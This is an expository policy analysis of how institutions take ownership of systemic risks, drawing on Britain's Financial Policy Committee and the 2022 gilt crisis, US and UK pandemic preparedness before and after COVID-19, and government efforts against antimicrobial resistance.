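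The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as later amended, requires the FPC to identify and monitor systemic risks and act to remove or reduce them. The committee's secondary aim is to support the government's economic policy. The Act does not authorise action that the committee thinks would significantly damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth.

The committee has thirteen members. Six work for the Bank, including the governor, who chairs the committee. The Chancellor appoints five from outside the Bank. The other two are the head of the FCA and a non-voting Treasury representative. The committee usually meets four times a year and publishes a record of each meeting.

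The Committee's strongest general power is to direct the PRA or FCA, which must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. A direction can cover only the types of measure that the Treasury has approved by order, such as limits on bank leverage or risky mortgages. It must apply to a class of firms rather than one named firm, and it cannot require a regulator to exceed its legal powers.

The FPC can also make recommendations on any subject within its remit. If it makes one to the PRA or FCA on a "comply or explain" basis, the regulator must follow it or publicly explain why not, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*. Since 2014 the committee has used recommendations to limit the share of new mortgages that are very large relative to the borrower's income. It can make general recommendations to other bodies, but they have no such duty.

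### The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is the one tool the FPC sets without going through another regulator. It is extra capital that banks must build up in good times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad ones. The committee sets it as a percentage of a bank's British loans after risk weighting, which counts safer loans at less than their full value.

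Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted loans, all in Britain. Its other capital requirements come to 10 percent and the buffer is 2 percent, so it needs £12 billion of capital and has exactly that much. A recession then costs it £1.5 billion, leaving £10.5 billion. At 12 percent, that supports only £87.5 billion of loans. The bank is allowed to use its buffer, but it then faces restrictions on dividends and bonuses, so it may prefer to cut lending by more than a tenth. If the FPC reduces the buffer to zero, the same capital supports £105 billion of loans and the bank need not cut lending.

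In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) cut the countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1 percent to zero. It estimated that the change could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. A lower buffer allows banks to lend more but does not require them to. The FPC later raised the rate in stages, reaching 2 percent in July 2023.

### Ownership compared with the American council

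The FPC has a stronger claim to own systemic risk than FSOC, its American counterpart, because it can give orders to the two main regulators. Unlike FSOC, it cannot single out a company; that is the job of the PRA or FCA. Its members can draw on the Bank's staff and data, and most of its Bank members work on finance full-time. The government's representative cannot block its decisions.

The FPC is subject to political influence. The Chancellor appoints its external members and writes to it at least once a year with recommendations, to which it must reply. In a December 2025 reply, the Bank's governor said the committee had relaxed its mortgage limit for individual lenders and lowered its benchmark for banks' main capital requirement from around 14 percent to around 13 percent (Bailey, 2025). He attributed the lower benchmark to changes such as better risk measurement and the reduced systemic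 importance of some banks. He also warned that much lower requirements could reduce long-run economic output. The committee published its reasoning, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the government's desire for growth and easier access to mortgages affected these decisions.

### The gilt crisis of 2022

Pension funds posed the most serious test of the FPC's reach. Many British employers have promised their staff fixed pensions, and the present value of those promises rises when long-term interest rates fall. To protect themselves, pension schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI), which often meant buying long-term government bonds (gilts) with borrowed money. When rates fell, the gilts gained value and offset the higher cost of the pensions.

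The borrowing became dangerous when rates rose. Suppose an LDI fund holds £100 million of gilts, £70 million of which it bought with borrowed money. If long-term rates rise by one percentage point, its gilts might lose about 20 percent of their value. The fund then has £80 million of gilts and still owes £70 million, so its own money has fallen from £30 million to £10 million. It must quickly get cash from its pension schemes or sell gilts, and selling pushes prices down further, as in the American repo market in 2008.

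On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Within days the interest rate on 30-year gilts had risen by more than a percentage point. Liability-driven investment (LDI) managers warned the Bank that they would have to sell large quantities of gilts into a market with few buyers. Funds that pooled many small pension schemes' money had particular difficulty, because the schemes' trustees could not supply cash fast enough. On 28 September the Bank, on the FPC's recommendation, offered to buy long-term gilts. It had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October, which gave the funds time to raise cash.

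The FPC had examined this risk in 2018 and concluded that regulators needed to monitor LDI funds' borrowing closely, but acting on that conclusion was harder. The Pensions Regulator had a duty to protect pension scheme members' benefits but no general duty to protect financial stability, and the FPC could not give it orders. The FCA supervised many of the fund managers, but the funds themselves were mostly based in Ireland and Luxembourg.

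These limits only partly explain the failure. The committee had a duty to watch the hazard and did so, but it did not use all of its limited authority. It could have made a formal recommendation to the Pensions Regulator before 2022 and pressed the FCA to set stricter standards for British managers. After the crisis it recommended minimum standards for the funds. In March 2023 it said they should be able to withstand a rise in rates of about 2.5 percentage points, and asked for the Pensions Regulator to take financial stability into account.

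The response was still much faster than in 2007. The Bank intervened three working days after the tax announcement, because one institution was watching the system and had the means to act. In January 2025 the Bank opened applications for a lending facility for insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds, so that in a severe disruption it can lend to them instead of buying gilts.

### Artificial intelligence in finance

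In April 2025 the FPC published a report on artificial intelligence in the financial system. It covered the use of AI in banks' and insurers' main decisions, trading by AI systems, dependence on outside AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The committee was concerned that many firms might rely on similar models and so make the same mistakes at the same time, such as underestimating a risk or selling the same assets when prices fell. Supervisors who check each firm separately could miss this danger, which gives the FPC a reason to study it. In late 2025 the committee also warned that share prices of technology companies focused on AI looked stretched and could fall sharply.

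So far the FPC has mostly monitored these risks. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. The committee also pointed out that the Treasury had not yet designated any technology companies as providers of critical services to finance. British regulators had gained the power to oversee such companies a year earlier, in 2025, but only once the Treasury designates them.

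## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

At the start of 2020 the United States had a lead department for pandemics, Health and Human Services (HHS), as well as a national biodefence strategy and several detailed response plans. But HHS could not give orders to the departments whose help it would need, and it had too little money to pay them.

### Who held what in 2019

Congress created a preparedness office within HHS in 2006. By 2019 the office ran the national stockpile of medical supplies and paid companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. Two older parts of HHS had separate roles. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked outbreaks, issued health advice and developed laboratory tests for new diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests, drugs and vaccines were safe and reliable enough to use.

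The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that mostly responds to storms and floods, had tools that HHS lacked. Once a president declares an emergency or major disaster under the 1988 Stafford Act, FEMA can draw on a standing disaster fund and assign paid work to other federal agencies. The National Security Council (NSC) staff in the White House could bring the departments together. The states held most of the power over daily life, including the power to close schools and businesses, and largely decided what health data to send to CDC.

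Federal plans from 2017 and 2018 put HHS in charge of a pandemic response and made FEMA responsible for coordinating wider support. They listed many tasks but did not specify how the government would organise itself under HHS. A plan can give a department a task, but if the department objects or has no money for it, only the president or Congress can settle the matter.

### The Crimson Contagion exercise

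HHS tested these arrangements in August 2019 with a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. The participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the NSC. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of flu in China and carried it around the world. The forecasts for the United States were 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths.

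According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department had no way to assign tasks to other departments during a pandemic. It could buy their services under a 1932 law, but it had no money readily available for this and could not request work outside its own legal powers. FEMA's disaster fund was probably unavailable too, because the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics and participants knew of no precedent for using the act for a natural disease outbreak. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies.

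Routine coordination was also poor. HHS and FEMA used different information systems and both briefed the NSC, so officials were unsure which agency's briefing was authoritative. States did not know which channels to use to request supplies. The report also warned that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

HHS was assessing its own powers, so it had an interest in concluding that it needed more. Even so, the shortage of money proved real. In late February 2020 the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion to fight COVID-19, and in early March Congress provided $8.3 billion. The exercise report is dated January 2020, which left no time to fix the problems it described.

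Crimson Contagion also failed to test the early response to an outbreak. It began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, when the government had already declared an emergency. The equivalent date in the real pandemic was in early March 2020. By then the country had lost most of February to a testing failure.

### Warnings from auditors and a reassuring ranking

GAO had found the same weakness across biodefence, which covers natural outbreaks and biological attacks. In 2011 it reported that more than two dozen presidential appointees had some responsibility for the field and that nobody was in charge of all of it. The National Biodefense Strategy of September 2018 created a steering committee, chaired by the health secretary, to review the agencies' work as a whole. GAO welcomed the strategy but reported in February 2020 that the agencies had not settled how the committee would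 make joint decisions or enforce them. Officials were especially unsure what would happen if a decision required moving money between agencies.

The first Global Health Security Index rated US preparedness more favourably. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019. It scored 195 countries on 140 questions, and the United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, against an average of 40.2.

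The Index mostly used public documents to check whether a country had laws, plans, laboratories and trained staff. It did not measure how well agencies would work together under pressure or whether political leaders would follow their own plans. The United States ranked lower for access to health care, at 175th, than it did overall.

Researchers disagree about whether such scores predict outcomes. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 infection rates, but countries with more trust in government and between citizens had fewer infections. In *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Index, reported that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths once they adjusted for age and unreported deaths. Both findings can be true, because infections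 and deaths are different outcomes, but neither suggests that the American ranking was a good forecast.

### The White House directorate

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the Obama administration set up a National Security Council directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Timothy Ziemer, who had led the global health directorate, left the government.

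The merger became a political issue in March 2020. Beth Cameron, who had led the original directorate under Obama, wrote in the *Washington Post* that Trump had closed the office and that its absence had slowed the response. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the work and most of the experts had remained. He argued that dealing with natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons requires much of the same expertise, and that the NSC staff had grown too large.

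Morrison was right that the function survived. NSC staff took part in Crimson Contagion, and some of them pressed for action on the new virus in January 2020. But the White House had lost a senior official whose only job was to prepare for epidemics and who might have noticed sooner that testing was going wrong. No one can show that such an official would have changed the president's decisions. Cameron's directorate never had its own budget or the power to command agencies, so restoring it would not have solved the problems that Crimson Contagion exposed.

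### How testing failed

CDC developed a test for the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it on 4 February. CDC then sent kits to about 100 public health laboratories. Within days, many laboratories reported that one component gave positive results in control samples that contained no virus. CDC later traced the problem to contamination and a design flaw. Laboratories could not use the kits with confidence until 26 February, when the agencies allowed them to leave out the faulty component.

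Few other laboratories could fill the gap. American hospital and university laboratories often use tests they have developed themselves, without FDA approval. But after the health secretary declared an emergency that justified special authorisation of coronavirus tests, the FDA expected these laboratories to apply for that authorisation. The rule was meant to keep out bad tests, but it delayed alternatives while the official test was failing. The FDA relaxed it on 29 February.

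CDC also limited testing, at first mainly to people who had recently been in China or had contact with a known case, so testing could not detect the virus spreading among people without such links. In late February, a California hospital waited several days for permission to test a patient who turned out to be the first known American case with no identified source.

The faulty kits were a case of incompetence, since CDC had the duty, staff and authority to make a working test. In 2023, the HHS inspector general blamed weak internal controls. The lack of a fallback was closer to a gap in ownership. CDC was responsible for its own test and the FDA for the quality of everyone's tests, but neither had to ensure that the country had enough tests. The health secretary, Alex Azar, had authority over both agencies and could have given someone that job in January, but he did not appoint a testing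 coordinator until mid-March.

South Korea, which found its first case at almost the same time as the United States, benefited from an earlier decision. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it had changed the law to allow emergency approval of tests. In late January 2020, health officials met companies and asked them to start developing test kits, and the officials approved the first kit on 4 February. By the end of that month, South Korea had tested tens of thousands of people, while the United States had tested a few thousand at most.

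American testing grew quickly in the spring, but federal and state officials still disagreed about who was responsible for it. In April the White House told states to lead on testing and described the federal government as the supplier of last resort. Many governors thought the federal government should buy the supplies, because states were bidding against one another for them.

The gap has lasted. For GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), auditors convened 19 experts, who suggested nearly 100 improvements and broadly agreed on the need for a national testing strategy with clear roles and a permanent forum for everyone involved. HHS had neither. In August 2026, its officials told GAO they were finishing a testing framework and expected to share it that December. They also pointed to an agreement with seven laboratory and health associations, but GAO judged that it left out too many federal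 agencies, hospitals and clinicians to count as a national forum.

### FEMA takes the lead

On 13 March 2020, six weeks after HHS had declared a public health emergency, Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. Within a week the White House had moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA. By mid-April Trump had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, which no president had done before. In August 2019 officials had worried about whether such declarations would be legal, but that depended largely on whether a president would be willing to sign them.

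The change gave the response a leader that had money and could assign work to other agencies, but the plans had not prepared FEMA for the job. FEMA usually brings supplies from the rest of the country to one stricken region, but this time every state needed the same masks and ventilators at once. FEMA led the operation but did not own the hazard, since HHS kept the medical expertise, a White House task force under Vice President Mike Pence made policy, and a separate White House team worked on supplies.

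### The British inquiry

Britain ranked second in the 2019 Global Health Security Index. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had been poorly prepared. The government had planned mainly for influenza. It concentrated on coping with illness and deaths and gave too little thought to preventing the spread of a different virus. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had not carried out most of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a large flu exercise held in 2016.

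Britain assigns each major risk to a lead department, and the health department was formally responsible for pandemics. Hallett found the wider system of committees and agencies "labyrinthine". She also rejected the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society, because a health department lacks both the expertise and the power to plan for school closures, economic collapse, and pressure on prisons and care homes. She recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, lead preparations for such emergencies. Her other recommendations included an independent statutory body to scrutinise preparations and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

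The American exercise and the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about two very different systems of government. Putting a health department in charge had made it responsible for decisions that belonged to many other departments.

### GAO's findings on HHS

GAO's *COVID-19* (January 2022) added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to the High-Risk List, GAO's register of federal activities in serious need of reform. The listing brings no immediate penalty, the Associated Press (2022) noted. The same shortcomings in leadership had hampered the responses to H1N1 flu, Zika and Ebola, according to Government Executive's *The Government's Top Watchdog Has Added Pandemic Response to Its High-Risk List* (2022).

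Of the 115 recommendations GAO had made on public health emergencies since 2007, HHS had carried out 33, GAO had closed another 10, and 72 were outstanding, according to Jercich in *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'*. By April 2023, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) put the total at 155, with 91 outstanding. The outstanding share had fallen from 63 to 59 percent, but the backlog had grown because GAO kept adding recommendations. HHS had also not built the network for sharing health data in near real time that the law had required since 2006.

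Since 2006, federal law has required the health secretary to set up an agreement under which HHS takes control of other departments' medical response assets in an emergency, except for members of the armed forces. In December 2024, GAO reported that HHS had never used this authority. Officials said that existing guidance was sufficient, that no agency had ever refused a request for coordination, and that taking control of other agencies' assets would go against the guidance's collaborative approach.

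This explanation is hard to reconcile with the department's complaint after Crimson Contagion that it could not assign tasks to anyone. The report on the exercise described the agreement as something the secretary "may" make, although the law uses "shall". An agreement limited to medical assets would have solved only part of the problem in 2020, because HHS would still have lacked money and control over other departments' non-medical work. Still, Congress had offered HHS some of the authority it lacked, and HHS had declined to use it to avoid upsetting other departments.

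The preparedness office and CDC began reforms after the pandemic, but GAO's *Public Health* (2023) said it was too soon to judge the results. In 2026 GAO still had the area on its High-Risk List and reported that HHS had split its work on learning from past emergencies between separate programmes, which made recurring problems harder to identify and resolve.

### The White House pandemic office

In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general. Its job was to coordinate the domestic response to outbreaks and oversee federal work on vaccines and treatments, according to HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023). It also had to send Congress a review of preparedness every two years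 and a longer-term outlook every five.

The office was clearly responsible for monitoring pandemic threats, but its authority came mostly from its closeness to the president. At its peak in 2024 it had 15 employees, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Much of their work went into a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

Infectious disease experts were relieved in February 2025 by reports that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, to lead the White House pandemic preparedness office, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. He resigned within months, and the office was empty from mid-2025. Accounts differ on his formal position. NOTUS describes him as the office's appointed leader, while Think Global Health reported that it had had no director since the inauguration.

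In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, an HHS official, in charge of the office, which had no other staff. It also appointed Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, to the NSC. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. Former officials praised both appointees but thought two people could not do the work. One former official blamed staff turnover for a delay in new rules on research that could make germs more dangerous. Trump had ordered the rules in May 2025, with deadlines of 180 days or less, but the White House had not issued them more than a year later.

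KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director in November 2026 and showed the post of global health security coordinator as vacant. At the end of that month, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named her acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Running the FDA would leave her little time for the pandemic office even if she kept both jobs.

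Bolton merged the earlier NSC directorate without asking Congress. The new office has a place in the White House and a duty set by Congress. Because it exists in law, a president cannot abolish it alone, but he can leave it empty or decline to use it.

### What clearer ownership could have changed

The case for clearer ownership is strongest for testing and supplies. Both required someone to place large orders early and to notice when the first plan failed, and in February 2020 no one was responsible for all of that. Earlier testing would have shown officials where the virus was spreading while case numbers were still small, but it would have saved lives only if governors, mayors and the president had acted on the results.

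Willingness to act was a political matter. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 19 March 2020 that he had wanted to play the danger down. Any federal agency responsible for the hazard would have reported to him, and good design does not make an agency harder for a president to overrule or ignore.

Federal organisation also cannot fully explain the death toll, because states that dealt with the same federal agencies fared very differently. In another *Lancet* study, published in 2023, Bollyky and colleagues compared states' COVID-19 death rates up to July 2022, adjusted for age and existing illness. Arizona's rate was almost four times Hawaii's. States with less poverty, more education, better access to health care and more trust between people tended to have lower death rates. These are correlations, and Hawaii had the advantage of being islands, but reorganising federal agencies would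 not have removed such differences quickly.

A federal agency responsible for preparedness could at least find out which states are poorly prepared. HHS gave states and other jurisdictions nearly $900 million for emergency preparedness in fiscal year 2024. It has defined 19 capabilities they need, such as large-scale laboratory testing and mass medical care. Yet HHS does not collect information on whether jurisdictions have these capabilities, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026).

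The vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, is the best American evidence of what a single owner can do. From May 2020 it combined HHS's medical expertise with the Pentagon's logistics under two named leaders. It had a specific goal and billions of dollars to pay for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The FDA authorised the first vaccine that December, which good management could not have achieved without years of earlier research. Vaccinating people depended on the states, most of which had received little money to prepare. The programme had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

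## Antimicrobial resistance and the lack of a natural owner

Antimicrobial resistance has never forced governments to decide within weeks who was in charge, as COVID-19 did, although resistant infections kill more than a million people a year. The damage builds up across hospitals, farms and rivers, and a different part of government is responsible for each.

### How resistance arises and spreads

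An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, but a few may survive because of a chance mutation or a resistance gene acquired from other bacteria. The survivors can then multiply with less competition. Bacteria can pass resistance genes between species, so harmless microbes in the gut can make dangerous ones resistant. Resistance spreads faster when people use more antibiotics, and even a correct prescription contributes a little.

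Antimicrobial resistance spreads between people, animals and the environment. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025), Britain used 706 tonnes of antibiotics in 2019, 68 percent in people and the rest in animals. Animals excrete between 30 and 90 percent of the antibiotics they receive, and people excrete a similar share. Manure carries drug residues and resistant bacteria onto fields, and sewage carries them into rivers. The bacteria return to people through food, water and contact with animals, and they cross borders with travellers and trade.

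The people who use antibiotics bear almost none of the harm from the resistance they add to. If one unnecessary course of tablets did £10 of harm this way, spread evenly over England's population of more than 55 million, the patient's share would be a tiny fraction of a penny. A doctor who refuses the prescription may face an argument and a small risk of missing a serious infection. A farmer who stops giving antibiotics to healthy animals may lose some of them to disease, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. In 2018 England's public health agency reported that 20 percent of antibiotic prescriptions in primary care were inappropriate.

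Effective antibiotics are a commons in the original sense because users exhaust them, as herders exhaust a shared pasture. The bodies that could restrain users are in what Buzbee described as a regulatory commons.

### Estimates of deaths

The most comprehensive estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, which publishes in *The Lancet* and counts deaths in two ways. Attributable deaths would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. Associated deaths would not have happened if the patients had never caught the resistant infections. The count of associated deaths is larger and includes the attributable ones, because some of these patients would have died even if their infection had been treatable.

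*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there were 1.14 million attributable deaths (95 percent uncertainty interval 1.00 to 1.28 million) and 4.71 million associated deaths (4.23 to 5.19 million) in 2021. It forecasts 1.91 million attributable deaths (1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million associated deaths (6.85 to 9.65 million) in 2050. Most of the forecast increase comes from a larger and older population.

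The real uncertainty is wider than these intervals. The forecast does not account for new resistant pathogens emerging, which could make it too low. Many poorer countries have few laboratories that can identify resistant bacteria, and seven of the 204 countries and territories had no usable data, so the model fills the gaps using data from neighbouring countries and other indicators.

The study also helps explain why resistance attracts so little attention. Annual deaths associated with resistance rose only slightly, from about 4.8 million in 1990 to 4.9 million in 2019. Greater resistance among bacteria added 675,000 deaths to the annual total, and population growth and ageing added another 2.5 million. But a fall in the death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, removed about 3.1 million. Progress in preventing and treating infections thus made the growth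 of resistance hard to see. It is also hard to see in official statistics, which usually record a cancer death when a cancer patient dies of a bloodstream infection that began at a drip line.

### Four levers in different hands

A health ministry can influence prescribing and hospital hygiene, but it usually has no authority over farms. An agriculture ministry can restrict antibiotics for animals, though farmers would bear the cost and hospitals would get much of the benefit. Environmental regulators can limit what farms and sewage works release into rivers. New drugs depend on companies, and an industry ministry can subsidise those companies but cannot order them to discover anything.

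Putting farming and the environment under one British department, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), has not solved the problem. Between 2020 and 2024 the government allocated £567 million directly to work on resistance. The health department and its agencies received 96 percent of this and Defra 3 percent. The split exaggerates the difference in domestic effort, because much of the health department's money went on research and overseas aid. Even so, Defra told the board overseeing the work that it would need more resources to manage its environmental commitments.

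None of these ministries is responsible for the market for new antibiotics. Developing an antibiotic can take 15 years and cost more than $1 billion. Doctors should then keep it in reserve for infections that resist older drugs, so the company sells very little of it. Nearly all the classes of antibiotic in use were discovered between 1928 and 1987. The Access to Medicine Foundation, a non-profit that monitors drug companies, found that the large companies it assesses had 60 antimicrobial projects in 2026, down from 92 in 2021 (Sabiiti, 2026, *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa*).

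Improving ordinary health care may matter more than developing new drugs. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that a steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, which cause many of the hardest infections to treat, would prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050. Better care for severe infections and wider access to existing antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes deaths unrelated to resistance and assumes that health systems everywhere approach rich-country standards by 2030. Even so, much of the remedy appears to lie in ordinary clinics and hospitals, which a specialist agency for resistance would not run.

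### Reviews, plans and councils

In 2014 the British government asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review antimicrobial resistance. His team projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, a figure that drew scientific criticism but helped bring resistance to the attention of heads of government. The figure is not directly comparable with the GRAM forecast, partly because it included malaria and HIV. In his final report in 2016, O'Neill called for less unnecessary use of antimicrobials, faster diagnostic tests and large payments to companies that develop useful antibiotics, but the review had no power to carry out these recommendations.

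In September 2014, President Obama created a task force to coordinate the US response to antimicrobial resistance, chaired jointly by the secretaries of defense, agriculture and health. The three could agree on a plan, but none could give orders to the other two. Obama also created an advisory council of outside experts, which Congress later wrote into law.

Academics who reviewed 114 countries' action plans ranked the American plan second, behind Norway's and ahead of Britain's. Yet the National Audit Office reported that a measure of high-risk resistance averaged 24.5 percent in the United States in 2019, compared with 10.8 percent in Britain and 5.7 percent in Denmark. Resistance reflects decades of antibiotic use, so these figures do not prove that the American plan failed. However, the ranking came from a desk review and, like the 2019 pandemic preparedness index, measured arrangements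 better than results.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN Environment Programme and the World Organisation for Animal Health share the global work on antimicrobial resistance. According to allAfrica's *Formation of the Quadripartite Technical Group On the Economics of Antimicrobial Resistance*, their joint secretariat is based at WHO, includes staff from the other three, and coordinates their activities within their existing mandates. The secretariat cannot direct the four organizations, which have no power to direct governments.

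The UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on resistance in 2016, when 193 countries signed a declaration without numerical targets. A second declaration, in 2024, set a target of cutting associated deaths by 10 percent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. It also called for at least 60 percent of countries to have funded plans by then. An early draft proposed cutting antimicrobial use in farming by 30 percent, but in the final text countries promised only a meaningful reduction. Naghavi and colleagues examined a similar 10 percent target for attributable deaths and forecast that the world would miss it by more than 150,000 deaths in 2030. The declaration did not divide its target for deaths among countries, so if the world misses it, no single government will have failed to meet it.

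The 2024 declaration also asked the four bodies to establish an independent panel on evidence in 2025, as an international working group had recommended in 2019. Under a draft described by the Global Strategy Lab (2025), a research group, a committee of 30 experts on human, animal, plant and environmental health would make the decisions. *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) gave 10 December 2025 as the planned launch date. In July 2026 the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's web page, *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*, still described the panel as a future body, though the page may have been out of date. The panel is meant to help governments compare and use evidence, which would strengthen the duty to monitor the hazard but add no authority to act on it.

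### Britain's results against its own targets

Britain's action plan for 2019 to 2024 is a useful test because it had numerical targets and an outside auditor. The National Audit Office found that the government had met only one of its five domestic targets.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve certain bloodstream infections linked to health care between 2016–17 and 2023–24 | Down 1.5 percent |
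| Cut specific drug-resistant infections in people by 10 percent between 2018 and 2025 | Up 13 percent by 2023 |
| Cut antibiotic use in people by 15 percent between 2014 and 2024 | Down 6 percent by 2023 |
| Be able to report by 2024 how many prescriptions had support from a diagnostic test or decision tool | Missed |
| Cut antibiotic use in food animals by 25 percent between 2016 and 2020 | Down 22.6 percent by 2020, target met in 2021 |

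The pandemic disrupted the plan and makes the trends hard to interpret, because infections and prescriptions fell while people stayed at home, then rose again. Officials also said they had based the first target on the health service's earlier success against MRSA, a resistant hospital infection, and had found the two problems were not comparable. But the plan had weaknesses that the pandemic does not explain. The health department and Defra also had 128 commitments without deadlines, separate from the targets, and had completed seven by January 2024. None of the five targets covered the environment.

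The best result came from farming, where the government spent least and relied on persuasion. Vets and farmers set up a task force, agreed on targets for each type of livestock and cut preventive use of antibiotics. The share of chicken sampled in shops that carried an important type of resistant *E. coli* fell from 45 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2022. This is evidence that progress does not always require a powerful public owner. However, the early cuts were probably the easiest, and total sales for food animals did not fall in 2023. The government has also left the industry to set its own next targets.

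The plan for 2024 to 2029 has 30 commitments and less demanding targets. It aims to keep the two kinds of infection at or below their 2019–20 levels and to cut human antibiotic use by 5 percent. Officials call these targets more realistic, but the auditors questioned whether meeting them would help the country towards its goal of reducing the burden of infection. The government also replaced the single delivery board with two, one for human health and one for animals, food and the environment, under a new strategy board. The delivery bodies still cannot move budgets between themselves, so the strategy board cannot easily shift money from hospitals to sewage even if the evidence supports doing so.

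By September 2025 the UK government classed 63 of the new plan's deliverables as on track, 18 as not yet started, 13 as at risk and 6 as complete, and it had cancelled two.

### Paying for antibiotics by subscription

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, took responsibility for one tool against resistance in July 2022, when it began paying for two antibiotics by subscription. Each drug's maker receives a fixed annual fee based on the drug's value to public health, however many doses doctors use. The company therefore has no reason to encourage extra prescriptions, and it still earns money if doctors hold the drug in reserve.

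The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, estimated the value of the first two drugs. The estimates were difficult because the institute had to model benefits 20 years ahead from limited trial data. Under the permanent scheme, the fee can reach £20 million a year per drug, and companies must meet standards for responsible manufacturing and use. NHS England estimated the first round of contracts at almost £1.9 billion over 16 years and expected to sign them in 2026.

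The scheme meets the four conditions of ownership for one narrow task. NHS England took on a specific commitment, has the authority to sign contracts, has a budget and can show auditors what it bought. It did not need permission from farmers or water companies.

The scheme has much less influence on drug development. Ten years at the highest fee would bring a company £200 million, well below the cost of developing an antibiotic. But Britain makes up only about 3 percent of the world market, and if buyers elsewhere paid in proportion to their market share, the same drug would earn about £670 million a year. The scheme can therefore support new research only if larger countries follow. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a subscription bill, the PASTEUR Act, in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and each version lapsed. British contracts can also cover existing drugs, and companies can spend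 the income on other things, so the money could secure supplies without producing any new antibiotics.

### Ownership without a disaster

Neglected hazards often reach the political agenda through a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm. Resistance has lacked one, yet it has been the subject of two UN meetings and a major review, and most countries have action plans for it. Advocates such as Sally Davies, England's former chief medical officer, and forecasts of future deaths partly made up for the lack of such an event, though they won attention and coordination more easily than money. At Davos in January 2026, Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, called resistance "a pandemic with a probability of 100%" and said the world had failed to mobilise significant resources against it, according to *Antimicrobial resistance pandemic will kill more people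 than cancer by 2050* (2026).

Climate policy shows that a government can go further without waiting for a single catastrophe. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 made ministers legally responsible for cutting emissions and created an independent committee that reports to Parliament on their progress, and ministers must reply to its reports. Many departments still control the sources of emissions, but Parliament can tell whether the government as a whole is failing. Britain's targets on resistance have no legal force, and ministers dropped the one on bloodstream infections in 2022. A similar law for resistance would be harder to write, because resistance involves many combinations of microbe and drug and can't be added up in tonnes as emissions can. It could still set separate targets for infections, prescriptions, farms and waste water.

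The British government now lists antimicrobial resistance among 26 chronic risks, which need sustained work more than an emergency response. Health and farming officials at first feared that this label would make resistance a lower priority, but later told the auditors that they expected the government to stay focused on it. As of early 2025, the auditors knew of no national emergency exercise that had included resistance.

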